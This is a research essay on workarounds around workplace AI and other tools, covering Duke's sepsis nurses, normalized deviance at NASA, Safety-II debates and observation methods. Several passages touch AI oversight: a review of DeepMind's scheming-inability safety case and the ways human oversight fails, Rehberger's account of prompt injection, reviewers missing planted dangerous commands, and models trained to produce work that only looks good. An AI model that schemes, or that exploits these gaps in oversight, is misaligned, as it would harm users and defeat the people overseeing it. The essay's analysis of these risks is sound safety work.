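When one person reads an AI tool's output and another acts on it, somebody has to connect the two. At Duke, rapid response nurses looked through patients' records for reasons to suspect sepsis and chose a good moment to phone the doctor. Neither step was in the original plan. If a hospital later attributes faster treatment to the model alone, it may cut the nurses' hours or replace them with staff who only read out the risk category. Doctors may then dismiss more of the calls, and patients the model correctly flagged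 would wait longer for treatment.

Nobody has reported this happening at Duke. The nearest observed case is the Finnish robot, whose breakdown harmed no patients but went unnoticed for weeks while the person who usually checked it was on holiday. Logs and job descriptions leave out such work, as Sohn and colleagues also found with the Shucle drivers. An analyst who examined the software would therefore credit the wrong part of the system with the safety function.

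### When the log records a success

Organisations learn from operators' workarounds only if somebody reports them or the system records them. But a successful workaround often leaves a record that suggests the work went as planned. If drivers speed to keep to the schedule, the log makes the schedule look achievable. If a hotline worker tones down the allegations so that a family's score doesn't rise unfairly, the data contain a milder report than the one she received. If a nurse taps "assessed" before seeing the patient, the hospital's figures show a prompt assessment.

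These records cause harm when somebody uses them. A planner may allow less time for the next trip because the last one arrived on schedule, so the drivers have to speed again, perhaps by more. A developer evaluating the ward tool may conclude that nurses can handle more alerts because they appear to answer every current one within five minutes.

Retraining can build the error into the model. Shi and colleagues warn that people judging AI output under time pressure make mistakes that developers then train into the system, so that it learns to produce work that only looks good. If a company trained an agent on the approvals of developers who caught 5 per cent of dangerous commands, the other 95 per cent would enter the training data marked as acceptable. The field studies of drivers, hotline workers and clinicians don't trace any workaround through retraining to an injury, so although the individual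 steps are well documented, their combined effect is still an inference.

When workers use unapproved tools, the organisation has no record of that use, and its hazard analyses don't cover it. If ChatGPT mistranslated a client's account of a threat, the Australian support worker who relied on the translation could misjudge the danger, and nobody could check afterwards what had gone wrong. The study of mental health workers documents such use but no injury from it.

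Approved tools can also go without a risk assessment. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires risk assessments only for high-risk systems, although an ordinary workplace tool may cause harm.

### What do the incident reports show?

Much of this harm is inferred, so evidence from real incidents would be valuable. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, whose survey found that developers favoured speed and workers favoured explanations, tried to provide some in their June 2026 paper. They downloaded 1,256 incidents from 2013 to November 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. The paper's abstract mentions 1,524 reports, a number that the rest of the paper doesn't explain. A language model classified 286 of the incidents as having happened at work, and 214 of those involved tasks that workers and developers had rated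 in the survey.

The survey covered 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative and practical. The language model classified 179 of the 214 incidents as ones that would not have happened without at least one mismatch with workers' preferences.

The most common mismatch, in 59 per cent of the affected tasks, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". In legal work, the usual problem was an AI that was too "imaginative". A South African legal team, for example, found that its AI tool had invented case law for an urgent court filing. Incidents caused by "fast" AI became less common over the years, while those caused by "imaginative" AI increased after 2022, when generative tools spread.

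In some of the incidents, harm occurred when people could not correct a system. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers penalised them for traffic and difficult routes and led to wrongful dismissals, with little human involvement. In another case, engineers could not turn off a bot that made decisions about field work, even when someone could see it was wrong. A risk analysis that assumed people could override the system would have been wrong in both workplaces.

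The overall percentages are much less informative. Almost any factual mistake by an AI tool could count as a lack of precision, and a more precise tool would nearly always have avoided it, so the most common finding is close to true by definition. To validate the model's judgements about traits, two researchers reviewed its answers and noted whether they agreed. They were therefore checking plausible AI output, and Shi and colleagues found that people corrected fewer errors in that situation. The paper also attributes 74 per cent of the mismatched tasks to developers' preferences, but its own count of 293 out of 378 is 78 per cent.

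The incident study's main weakness as evidence about adaptations is that it relies on news reports. Journalists report lawsuits and dismissals, but they are unlikely to hear about a clinician who signs a note without reading it when nothing goes wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed everyday experiences and suggest that future studies include informal activities at work. The study therefore confirms that workplace AI has harmed people, but it can't show how often adaptations contribute to the harm or prevent it.

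### Could the analysts have known?

A hazard analyst could reply that all of these hazards fit the existing methods. Once analysts know that drivers speed to recover lost time, they can add "driver exceeds the speed limit to meet the schedule" to a failure mode and effects analysis, just as they can add "reviewer approves command without reading it".

An example that predates current AI tools shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an analysis of lung cancer radiotherapy at a British hospital. Seven people spent about 30 hours on it and identified 36 ways the process could fail. When the researchers compared these with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, they found that the analysis had missed 13, so they added four new entries. They cite a similar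 study in which an analysis missed 13 of 33 incidents.

Most of the 13 incidents the analysis missed were ordinary. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, two were scans that staff failed to take, and one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. Only a software fault was unpredictable in the manufacturer's view. The team had concentrated on what people might do wrongly and paid little attention to what they might do late or not at all. Leaving a tool unopened or a draft unread is also an omission, so an analysis with the same focus would tend to miss it. None of the 38 incidents was reported to have harmed a patient, and the 13 were generally minor.

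The hazards an analysis finds also depend on who carries it out and how. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same London service for patients taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both had the same facilitators and map of the work. A two-hour brainstorming method produced 61 risks, and a six-hour version of failure mode and effects analysis produced 72. Each method found fewer than half of the risks the other found. The workshops' findings also overlapped little with risks already identified through staff interviews and incident investigations.

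So a hazard missing from one analysis may still have been foreseeable. But hospitals often rely on a single method. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used failure mode and effects analysis, and only 12 combined two techniques.

Many of the hazards in this section were foreseeable, at least in outline. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own goals. The reviewers objected that the argument relied on human oversight without properly specifying how that oversight would work. They listed automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure among oversight's predictable failure modes, and warned that the AI might produce more output than people could realistically review. These problems could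 be predicted without watching anyone at work, just as a transport planner could have predicted that some drivers would speed when running late, or a manager could have predicted that a ban on ChatGPT would not stop everyone from using it.

The size of a hazard is much harder to foresee than its existence. An analyst could have predicted that developers would sometimes approve dangerous commands, but would have had little basis for predicting a catch rate of 13.6 per cent rather than 90 per cent. Measurement is also the only way to establish how far a reviewer's errors overlap with the model's.

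Even experienced analysts can rate the wrong version of a failure. The radiotherapy team scored each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurred and how hard it was to detect, then multiplied the three scores. When they scored a doctor outlining the tumour incorrectly, they imagined a serious and fairly obvious error, and the total was 120 (8 × 3 × 5). Gilmore and Rowbottom rescored it as a subtle error, which is less severe but more frequent and harder to detect, and the total doubled to 240 (6 × 5 × 8). AI tools that make plausible mistakes are likely to raise the same problem.

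Local details are the hardest to predict. Workshop participants could foresee that software for outlining organs would make mistakes with unusual patients, but probably not that it would swap left and right for patients lying face down, or that a doctor at one centre would like to treat some patients in that position.

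## Are workarounds resilience or normalized deviance?

Once a hospital finds out that nurses tap "assessed" before they reach the bedside, it can forbid the habit, tolerate it or change the tool. Safety researchers would give it conflicting advice. Some see adaptations like this as the main reason imperfect systems work at all, while others see them as how organisations drift into accidents. Most of their evidence predates today's AI tools and comes from hospitals, spacecraft and other settings. The disagreement still matters because many habits around these tools are new and nobody yet knows how they will turn out.

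### Why things usually go right

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) argues that safety managers study too few events. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 times, hardly anyone asks why it went right the other 9,999 times. The usual approach, which the paper calls Safety-I, aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. The paper proposes an alternative, Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right.

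Hollnagel and colleagues claim that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of emergency staff who order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, and decide which patients can wait. These habits usually keep the department running, but they could also combine with something unexpected and harm a patient. A hospital that banned them would lose the successes along with the failures, so Hollnagel and colleagues want investigators to start with how the work normally succeeds.

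*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Richard Cook, makes a similar case in 18 short propositions. Cook argues that complex systems always contain flaws and keep running because people make them function anyway. Those people have to produce results and prevent accidents at the same time, but outsiders tend to notice only the production while all is well and only the prevention after an accident. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, David Woods and colleagues, draws a conclusion for managers, contrasting safety through centralized control with safety through "guided adaptability".

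Some adaptations clearly add protection. Verhagen and colleagues describe an experienced secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking anticoagulants before surgery, although this wasn't formally her job. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, she could phone the doctor and ask whether the difference was deliberate. This is only an anecdote, but few safety researchers would want her to stop.

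### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal between sections of a booster rocket. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

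The sociologist Diane Vaughan started studying the Challenger accident because she believed managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. She later told Davies (1996) that she had been wrong and that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. The waiver, for example, was a formal NASA procedure, as she explains in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The presidential commission had interpreted waivers as managers recklessly setting requirements aside.

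Vaughan found a slower process, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers would find a sign of trouble in the booster joints, acknowledge it officially, review the evidence and accept the risk, and the shuttle would fly again. Each review compared the problem with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. The engineers couldn't observe the seals during a flight, so they took the shuttle's repeated returns as evidence that their repairs worked.

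The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the next one would be safe. If every flight has the same chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. That stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 12 per cent, so 24 safe flights did not rule out a disaster on one flight in nine. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, and Challenger's last launch, the programme's 25th, was unusually cold.

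People who borrow Vaughan's term usually mean broken rules. Columbia Magazine defines it as departures from norms, in this case safety protocols, but also reports that NASA consistently followed its own decision structure. This matters when looking for the problem elsewhere, because an auditor who checked only whether NASA's staff obeyed the rules could have missed the most important change, which was in what the rules allowed them to accept.

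The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in a 1997 paper why organisations move in this direction. In his model, people work within three limits, set by financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers try to avoid financial failure and workers try to avoid exhaustion, so together they move towards the limit of safety, which nobody can see clearly. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives an example from American hospitals, which added checklists and other safeguards as they moved complex procedures to cheaper outpatient units. Doctors and nurses often waived these safeguards to save time.

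When people cross the limit by skipping a step and have no accident, they also wrongly conclude that the step was unnecessary.

### Leveson against Hollnagel

Nancy Leveson, the engineer associated with the STPA hazard analysis method, co-edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006 but has since become one of Hollnagel's sharpest critics. In *Safety III* (2020), she objected that Safety-I bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for the past 70 years. Her 2026 paper extends the criticism to health care, arguing that hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection, so it is wrong to describe existing practice as waiting for accidents and then reacting.

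Leveson also considers "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing toxic waste. She thinks people learn little from success, because a practice that has worked so far may be safe only in the conditions they have already met. In one real case, a nurse had never given a certain drug before surgery, and this had never caused harm. The hospital then introduced a new procedure that required the drug, but nobody told the nurse, and everyone assumed somebody else was giving it. An investigation using Leveson's methods identified these causes only after the third occurrence.

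Her most useful argument is that people can adapt safely only if the system's design lets them. Drawing on Rasmussen, she says they need the information to detect that something is going wrong, accurate information about the current state in time to act on it, and some means of intervening. In the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, highly trained operators tried to adapt but couldn't make up for the loss of electrical equipment that the tsunami had flooded.

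Hollnagel's supporters have answered some of these criticisms. *What Safety-II Isn't* calls it a misconception that Safety-II looks only at success, and says it also covers accidents and near misses. Verhagen and colleagues take the charge of oversimplification seriously, but regard Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. Strict routines suit a specialised clinic that does the same operation many times a day, while a team treating patients with several illnesses needs more freedom. In 2015, Hollnagel and colleagues themselves recommended combining the two.

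Their paper is not entirely consistent on this, because it also states that safety "cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". Leveson's counterexample is the locked cockpit door, which constrains pilots' normal work to keep attackers out. She is right that constraints sometimes improve safety, even if they occasionally prevent a useful adaptation.

The two sides agree more than their labels suggest. Leveson accepts that people usually vary their work for good reasons and that engineers depend on them to do so. She worries about variation only when it crosses a safe limit. *safe by design* (2020), a software blog post, describes the remaining disagreement as one over depending on human adaptation, which Leveson considers dangerous and resilience engineers consider inevitable. Such dependence can be both.

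Neither side has much proof from hospitals. Verhagen and colleagues found few studies that had developed an intervention based on Safety-II and tested whether it improved care. Leveson points to aviation's falling accident rates and to promising early attempts in health care. But aviation has changed in many ways at once, and she helped create the methods she recommends.

### Nurses and the barcode scanner

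The best-known hospital evidence on workarounds comes from barcode scanning. To prevent mix-ups, many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and a computer checks that they match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) documents 15 types of workaround, with 31 types of cause, at five American hospitals. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts or doorframes and scanned those instead. The causes included soaked or chewed wristbands, failed batteries and dropped wireless connections. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2 per cent of patients and 10.3 per cent of medications.

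If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband barcode on the doorframe, the computer checks the drug against that copy and will approve the dose even if she is with the wrong patient. But a patient in pain whose wristband won't scan still needs the drug, and withholding it until someone prints a new band could also cause harm.

Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson explained in 2003 why such fixes last. When something was missing or broken, the hospital nurses they studied usually found a way to continue caring for the patient, and seldom told anyone who could remove the cause. They were short of time, and coping alone was part of being good at the job. So each nurse solves the problem for one patient, and the managers who could replace the faulty scanners never learn how often they fail. Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, likewise note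 that a workaround can get past an immediate obstacle without fixing the underlying problem.

In their interviews with 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital, one nurse said they skipped steps because even thirty seconds was a lot of time. Others were unsure what they had done during a shift and went back over it on the way home, trying to remember. One of them asked herself whether she had disinfected her hands after touching a patient.

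Researchers can't yet say how often workarounds help or harm. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviews 58 studies. Only 17 of them defined "workaround", and few measured any effects. The review concludes that workarounds enable care but may also compromise it.

*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) explains why nurses find the question uncomfortable. The researchers observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals and interviewed 45 nurses about an electronic medication system. The nurses described workarounds as a mark of expertise, but also as unsafe for patients and themselves. Most felt torn between following policy and being a "good nurse", who works efficiently, helps colleagues and puts the patient first. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers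 routinely saw.

The study shows that a manager who asks about workarounds may get a false answer, but it covers nurses' feelings more than patients' outcomes, so it doesn't show that the good nurses were right. Punishing people who admit to workarounds, or rewarding those who report none, would probably make false answers more common. Leveson cites industries that rewarded groups for having the fewest accidents and incidents, where reports fell but serious accidents increased.

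### Is trusting a language model normalized deviance?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, summarises and quotes it. Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though models don't consistently follow instructions. He is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so organisations reason that "it worked last time" and relax or drop human review. He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

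Whether a workaround counts as normalized deviance depends on which rule people are breaking and who made it. A clinician who signs an AI scribe's note unread breaks an explicit rule, since official guidance requires her to verify it. A developer who stops reviewing AI-written code also breaks one if his employer requires the review. These are cases of normalized deviance if the clinician or developer and their colleagues come to consider the practice acceptable because nothing has gone wrong.

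But many of the practices Rehberger worries about break no rule. A developer who lets a coding agent run commands without asking is using a setting that the vendor provides. A vendor that makes automatic approval the default has changed the rule. This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where the people responsible for the standard lowered it by accepted procedures. Rehberger's comparison therefore fits better than it would if NASA's managers had been breaking rules.

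Whether a change counts as normalized deviance depends partly on why the standard changed. The term fits a company that drops its review only because the agent has behaved well so far. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it published a test with planted dangerous commands, in which the automated reviewer did much better than the human testers. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but calling its decision normalized deviance would be unfair because it measured the hazard.

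A record without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for the shuttle. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle flights, a developer who has had 1,000 sessions without an incident can rule out only a rate above about one in 330 sessions. If 1,000 colleagues each run one session a day, her experience is compatible with three incidents a day across the company. The calculation also treats incidents as random, whereas an attacker looks for a weakness and can use it against many customers at once.

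### Five questions to ask before an accident

Together, the two positions and the hospital studies suggest five questions an organisation could ask about a practice while it is still going well.

1. Does it use up a safety margin or restore one? A margin is the spare time, distance, staffing or checking that absorbs a mistake. Rasmussen's drift uses up margins, while the secretary's checklist added one.
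2. Does whoever owns the risk know about it? The owner is the person or organisation with the authority to accept the risk and the means to change the conditions behind it. Tucker and Edmondson's nurses rarely told that person.
3. Would anyone notice a failure in time? This is one of Leveson's conditions for safe adaptation. A nurse who forgets to disinfect her hands gets no warning, and an infection days later is hard to trace to her.
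4. Can people reverse it? Leveson's simple example is the "undo" button. A launch has none.
5. Does it outlast its reason? The nurse who left out the drug before surgery had a sound habit until the procedure changed.

The questions are deliberately not about whether anyone is breaking a rule, because NASA's managers followed their rules and the secretary did something no rule required.

The answers differ in importance and don't add up to a score. The effect on the safety margin matters most, because it shows whether the practice makes the work safer or more dangerous. Poor detection and irreversible harm make a failure worse. A practice can continue for a long time before anyone corrects it if the owner doesn't know about it or the original reason for it no longer applies.

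It also helps to judge actions separately when they occur together. The nurse in the ward example delayed her visit to a flagged patient and tapped "assessed" before she had seen him. The delay looks like resilience. Although it reduced his safety margin, she spent the time on a confused patient in more immediate danger and had a reason to think the flagged patient was well. Tapping "assessed" early is much harder to defend, because its only benefit to her was a quiet phone and it left a false record.

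### Four practices compared

The same questions give different answers for four practices that researchers have documented around working tools.

| Question | Duke's nurses read the chart before calling | Drivers speed to recover delays | Developers write broad standing allow-rules | Emergency doctors leave the AI tool closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the margin | Restores some | Uses it up | Uses it up | Forgoes an extra check |
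| Owner knows? | Later, partly | Probably not | Often unclear | Only if it tracks use by hour |
| Failure noticed in time? | Sometimes | Rarely | Deletions perhaps, leaks often not | Often not |
| Reversible? | Usually | Not after a crash | Only with backups, and leaks never | Until the patient leaves |
| Outlasts its reason? | Not while scores lack reasons | The reason returns daily | Easily | Possibly, after an update |

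Duke's nurses have the strongest claim to resilience. Most of the tool's high-risk flags were false alarms, so it was useful for nurses to read the chart before calling the doctor, even if a misleading chart could occasionally weaken a correct warning. The nurses also waited for a good moment to phone. That delay used up time the patient might not have had, so a hospital should limit it.

Speeding is the worst of these workarounds, and it saves little time. Driving at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 50 saves six minutes over 30 kilometres, and few shared rides in a town are that long. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it increases by 44 per cent. Passengers and pedestrians bear much of the added risk without having agreed to it. The only evidence is one driver's admission, which can't show that speeding had become normal among his colleagues, but waiting for proof would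 mean waiting for a crash.

Whether an allow-rule is resilience or normalized deviance depends on how broad it is and what the agent can reach. A rule that covers one test script on an isolated copy of a project adds little risk, and fewer prompts may leave the developer more attention for the rest. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program on a machine with customer data is much riskier. The prompts it replaces were a poor safeguard, since most testers approved the dangerous command anyway, but they still stopped some mistakes. The rule also remains in force after the developer has forgotten why she wrote it. The risk may not be hers to accept, because the data belong to her employer's customers.

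The emergency doctors fit neither label well. SHAKED gave them an additional opinion, so a doctor who doesn't open it is practising much as doctors did before they had it. Skipping it late in a long shift is harder to defend than skipping it for an easy case. The same behaviour leaves less margin for error, and is more dangerous, if managers have since cut senior cover or shortened reviews because they expect the tool to catch mistakes.

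### Does the verdict depend on hindsight?

Cook would distrust all these verdicts. Once people know an accident happened, the warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time, and the operators look careless. He argues that everything practitioners do is a gamble, including the actions that turn out well. *Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, also discusses how knowing the outcome affects whether people call something an error. On this view, whether speeding counts as "deviance" or "resilience" depends on whether the driver hits someone or gets the passengers there on time.

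The five questions reduce this problem because people can answer them without knowing the outcome. On the evening before Challenger's launch, managers knew that the forecast was colder than the engineers' limit, that nobody could observe the seals in flight and that nobody could undo a launch. They could have given worrying answers that evening.

They could have given some of the same answers before earlier flights, which landed safely. The crews on those flights had run a real risk and been lucky, so warnings based on those answers would not really have been false alarms. But an organisation can't stop every activity that fails one of these questions, and managers who hear many warnings that come to nothing will start to ignore them.

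Hindsight can also affect the choice of examples. Challenger is famous because it exploded, and warning signs derived only from disasters may be just as common in organisations that never have one. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which she calls her "negative case" (Vaughan, 2024), a system that mostly gets things right. The five questions need a similar test. Raters who didn't know the outcomes could apply them to practices that had ended well and badly, and researchers could see whether the answers differed.

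Some limits cannot be seen in advance, however carefully people ask. The nurse in Leveson's surgical case could not have known that an omission that had always been harmless was now dangerous, and the fault lay with whoever introduced the procedure without telling her. The remedy depends on whether we judge her by what she knew at the time or by the result.

To limit the influence of hindsight, Vaughan read documents written before the accident and interviewed NASA's staff only later, because she expected such a public disaster to have distorted their memories. An organisation can make this kind of review easier by recording why it accepts a practice while the practice is still going well. NASA kept such records, but to avoid its mistake, an organisation would have to compare the practice with the original standard as well as the last exception each time it adds an entry.

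## How can the actual work around AI tools be observed?

An organisation can judge a practice only if it knows about it, and the people who could describe a workaround often have reasons to keep quiet. The most direct way to find out is to watch people work. In shadowing, a researcher follows one person through a shift and notes what they do, when and with whom. In ethnography, the researcher spends weeks or months in a workplace, learns its language and talks to people as well as watching them. Both methods can reveal work that leaves no record, such as the nurses' careful phone calls at Duke. But an observer may miss rare events and can't see what people are thinking.

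### Watching emergency dispatchers in Wales

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied a control centre to find out whether and where an AI tool could help, before anyone built one. The centre receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. Two people, usually a clinician and an experienced allocator, watch the full list of calls for patients who need a specialist critical care team, which can do at the scene what is normally done only in hospital. They send a team about 15 times a day. The ordinary ambulance service deals with every call, whether or not they send a team.

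Observation alone would not have explained how the workers choose. Each has at least four screens, a tablet, a phone and a radio, and they talk to each other in fragments. Their remarks at first seemed unconnected to the researcher, because both speakers were following the same stream of calls and often did not need to say what they were referring to. The ethics approval also required the researcher to sit where the screens were unreadable.

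The researcher spent more than 50 hours learning the work at the desk, and about 50 more in formal and informal discussions. Shift handovers were useful because staff explained aloud what was going on. Away from the desk, staff went through what the researcher had seen and gave their reasons, often by recalling patients from their own field work who had surprised them.

The researcher also spent five hours developing and testing categories of exchange, then counted each kind during a further 17 hours of observation. Staff spoke to each other or to somebody else about once every two minutes. Updates on the overall situation, such as which team would soon be free, were much more common than exchanges about a particular call. In the busiest hour of one shift, the pair asked for 11 such updates and volunteered four. In the busiest hour of another, the same allocator and a different partner asked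 for two and volunteered 20. A visitor who saw only one of those shifts could have misunderstood how the team communicates.

The study separated what looks like one decision into three. Staff first decide whether to open a call, based on a single line in a list that can hold 250 calls. They then decide whether to find out more by listening in or contacting the scene, and finally whether to send a team.

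Staff strongly preferred help with the first decision, though a developer might aim to help with the final one because it matters most and has the most information behind it. When deciding whether to send a team, staff listen for clues such as a baby crying in the background of a call about a choking child, and they ask how far a cyclist landed from the van. They also know which crew has which skills and which hospital is short of capacity that day, much of which isn't in any database. They would want to check an algorithm's advice, and they expected this to be slower than questioning a colleague.

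Wilson and colleagues had given a lot of weight to technical obstacles, such as getting data out of existing systems, but the clinicians' preference led them to focus entirely on the first decision. They propose an unobtrusive score beside each call in the existing list. The information needed is already in one system, and staff could give feedback on a few of the scores each shift. An earlier feature meant to help with this decision let call-takers flag calls for the team, but they flagged many of the wrong ones and missed many of the right ones. It only created extra work and was eventually dropped.

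The recommendation has two weaknesses. The screens were unreadable, so the researcher could not directly watch staff choose which calls to open, which is the decision the score is meant to support. Staff's objections to AI at the later steps were predictions about a tool nobody had built, so they are also a kind of work-as-imagined.

### Asking people about their own work

People asked how they use a tool may simply describe the official procedure. Interviews about specific incidents are better at revealing what they actually do. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed with firefighters, the interviewer and interviewee build a timeline of one real case. They then go back to each decision and discuss what the interviewee noticed and what might have changed their mind. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective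 science* includes this method among techniques for capturing the knowledge and strategies behind expert performance. But people remember dramatic cases best, so routine habits such as clicking "approve" are unlikely to come up.

Journey mapping covers a longer stretch of work. Participants draw the steps they took towards a goal, including the waits, the people they had to ask and the points where they got stuck. The method would suit work that crosses departments, such as correcting the errors that the Finnish robot reported. A map tends to make the path look tidier than it was, and people can leave out detours that embarrass them.

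In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) included a similar drawing exercise in a seven-month study of eight master's students in Paris who were also doing professional work, such as internships. The students donated more than 600 chatbot conversations, wrote about 400 pages of notes and discussed them in regular meetings. The conversations record what the students typed, and the notes and discussions explain what it was for. This method can uncover AI use that no employer knows about, but it takes a lot of work from participants, and the researchers paid them for it.

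In an autoethnography, researchers study their own experience. Lee and colleagues' autoethnography of the university Copilot project drew on one author's field notes, recollections and emails. That author had privately developed the program that condensed the spending log, so an outside observer might never have heard of it. More of the hidden effort went into office politics. A manager publicly questioned the author's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the initiative cost nothing and go through central approval. Bureaucracy blocked progress for months until a senior academic intervened.

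No software log would have recorded any of this. But the paper gives only the author's interpretation of the managers' motives. A manager who seemed to the author to be defending his territory might have been reasonably concerned about an unofficial system.

Researchers can also study accounts they did not ask for by searching online forums for a topic and classifying what people wrote, as in the Reddit study of AI scribes. These accounts can be frank, but people with a complaint are probably more likely to post.

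### What logs and recordings capture

Usage logs cover far more work than an observer can, but a tool can appear popular or little used depending on what analysts count. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports on an AI scribe in a network of emergency departments. About half of the clinicians used it, but it produced under 9 per cent of all notes. About a quarter of the recordings that clinicians started never led to a signed AI note, for reasons that can't be determined from counts alone.

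Logs can also help detect workarounds. Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, asked 15 people to enter data into three simple apps, none of which used AI. The apps logged entries, keystrokes, clicks and timing. In each app, 15 of the 26 records did not fit the form. For example, a student might have a grade of 105 when the maximum was 100, or an employee might have three phone numbers when the form had only one box for them.

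The researchers compared each entry with the original record. Participants changed the data to fit the form, used part of the form for something else, explained the problem in a comment box, or left information out. Some who had to record "A/C" as an office amenity ticked "fan" instead. Participants tried to deal with the problem in all but 22 of 675 cases. They became faster with practice and nearly always treated the same type of problem the same way.

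Every participant must have used workarounds, since each had 45 difficult records to enter. Yet only 80 per cent agreed in the exit survey that they had found another way to enter the difficult records. The rest may not have thought of leaving out two phone numbers as a workaround, though the researchers counted it as one.

The log did not show people's reasons. Survey comments suggested that some participants had assumed a box could hold only one value, although the designers had made it editable. The method also relied on the researchers knowing what was in the original records, which they had written. An employer that found "fan" in its own database would have no reason to suspect an error, so it would need the source document, or something similar, to check the entry against.

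Screen recordings show some of what happens between log entries. Researchers play them back and label each stretch of activity, as METR did with the developers in its study. A recording can show that somebody scrolled past a change without pausing, but not whether a person with a still screen is thinking or on the phone. Labelling is slow, and recordings may capture passwords or patients' details.

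### Experiments and planted errors

None of these methods shows how the same work would have gone without the tool. A randomised trial like METR's can estimate this, but the average effect may reveal little about how people adapted. The people who rely most on a tool may also refuse to work without it, as METR found in its later experiment.

Simulation lets researchers stage situations that would be rare or dangerous in real work. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on AI tools for patients' messages, recommends an isolated test system because early tests in live records could endanger patients and damage data. Researchers can give every participant the same cases and plant errors in the AI's output, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Because they know what the errors are, they can measure how often people catch them. But a simulated clinic has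 no patients waiting, and the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's real ones.

### Putting the findings into a model

Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) can combine such findings in one picture. It describes work as a set of functions, the activities needed to produce a result. As *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients* explains, analysts draw each function as a hexagon with six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, control and time. They connect two functions when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. On the invented ward, "assess the flagged patient" has the alert as its input and the written procedure as its control. One precondition is that somebody is sitting with the confused patient. This is the output of another function, "ask a colleague for help", so the model would include the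 colleague's help. Analysts then consider how each function varies from day to day and how those variations could combine, for example when a busy night produces more alerts and leaves no colleague free.

The quality of a FRAM model is limited by the information that goes into it. To design a robotic assistant, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026), in *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, based their model on 28 wound dressing changes they observed in a German hospital. They scanned the materials and pressed keys to record events as they happened. At first they recorded who was speaking, but this wasn't useful because the patient and the person treating the wound talked almost constantly. With a revised set of keys, they found that human assistants often handed over materials without a word from anyone, so a robot that waited for spoken requests would be a poor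 substitute.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew on public documents to model the use of a coding agent at a generic AI company. Their model can reveal weaknesses in the arrangements those documents describe, but it can't show how developers actually work. They add that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly produce different results.

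### Do staff check the output?

Estimates of how often users check AI output depend on the method, and even surveys disagree. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that 84.6 per cent of users said they cross-checked AI output against outside sources, while *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than one in three verified it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), nearly 95 per cent said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, which could mean every day or once a year. Observed behaviour suggests less checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users clicked on ChatGPT's references only about 12 per cent of the time, though they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

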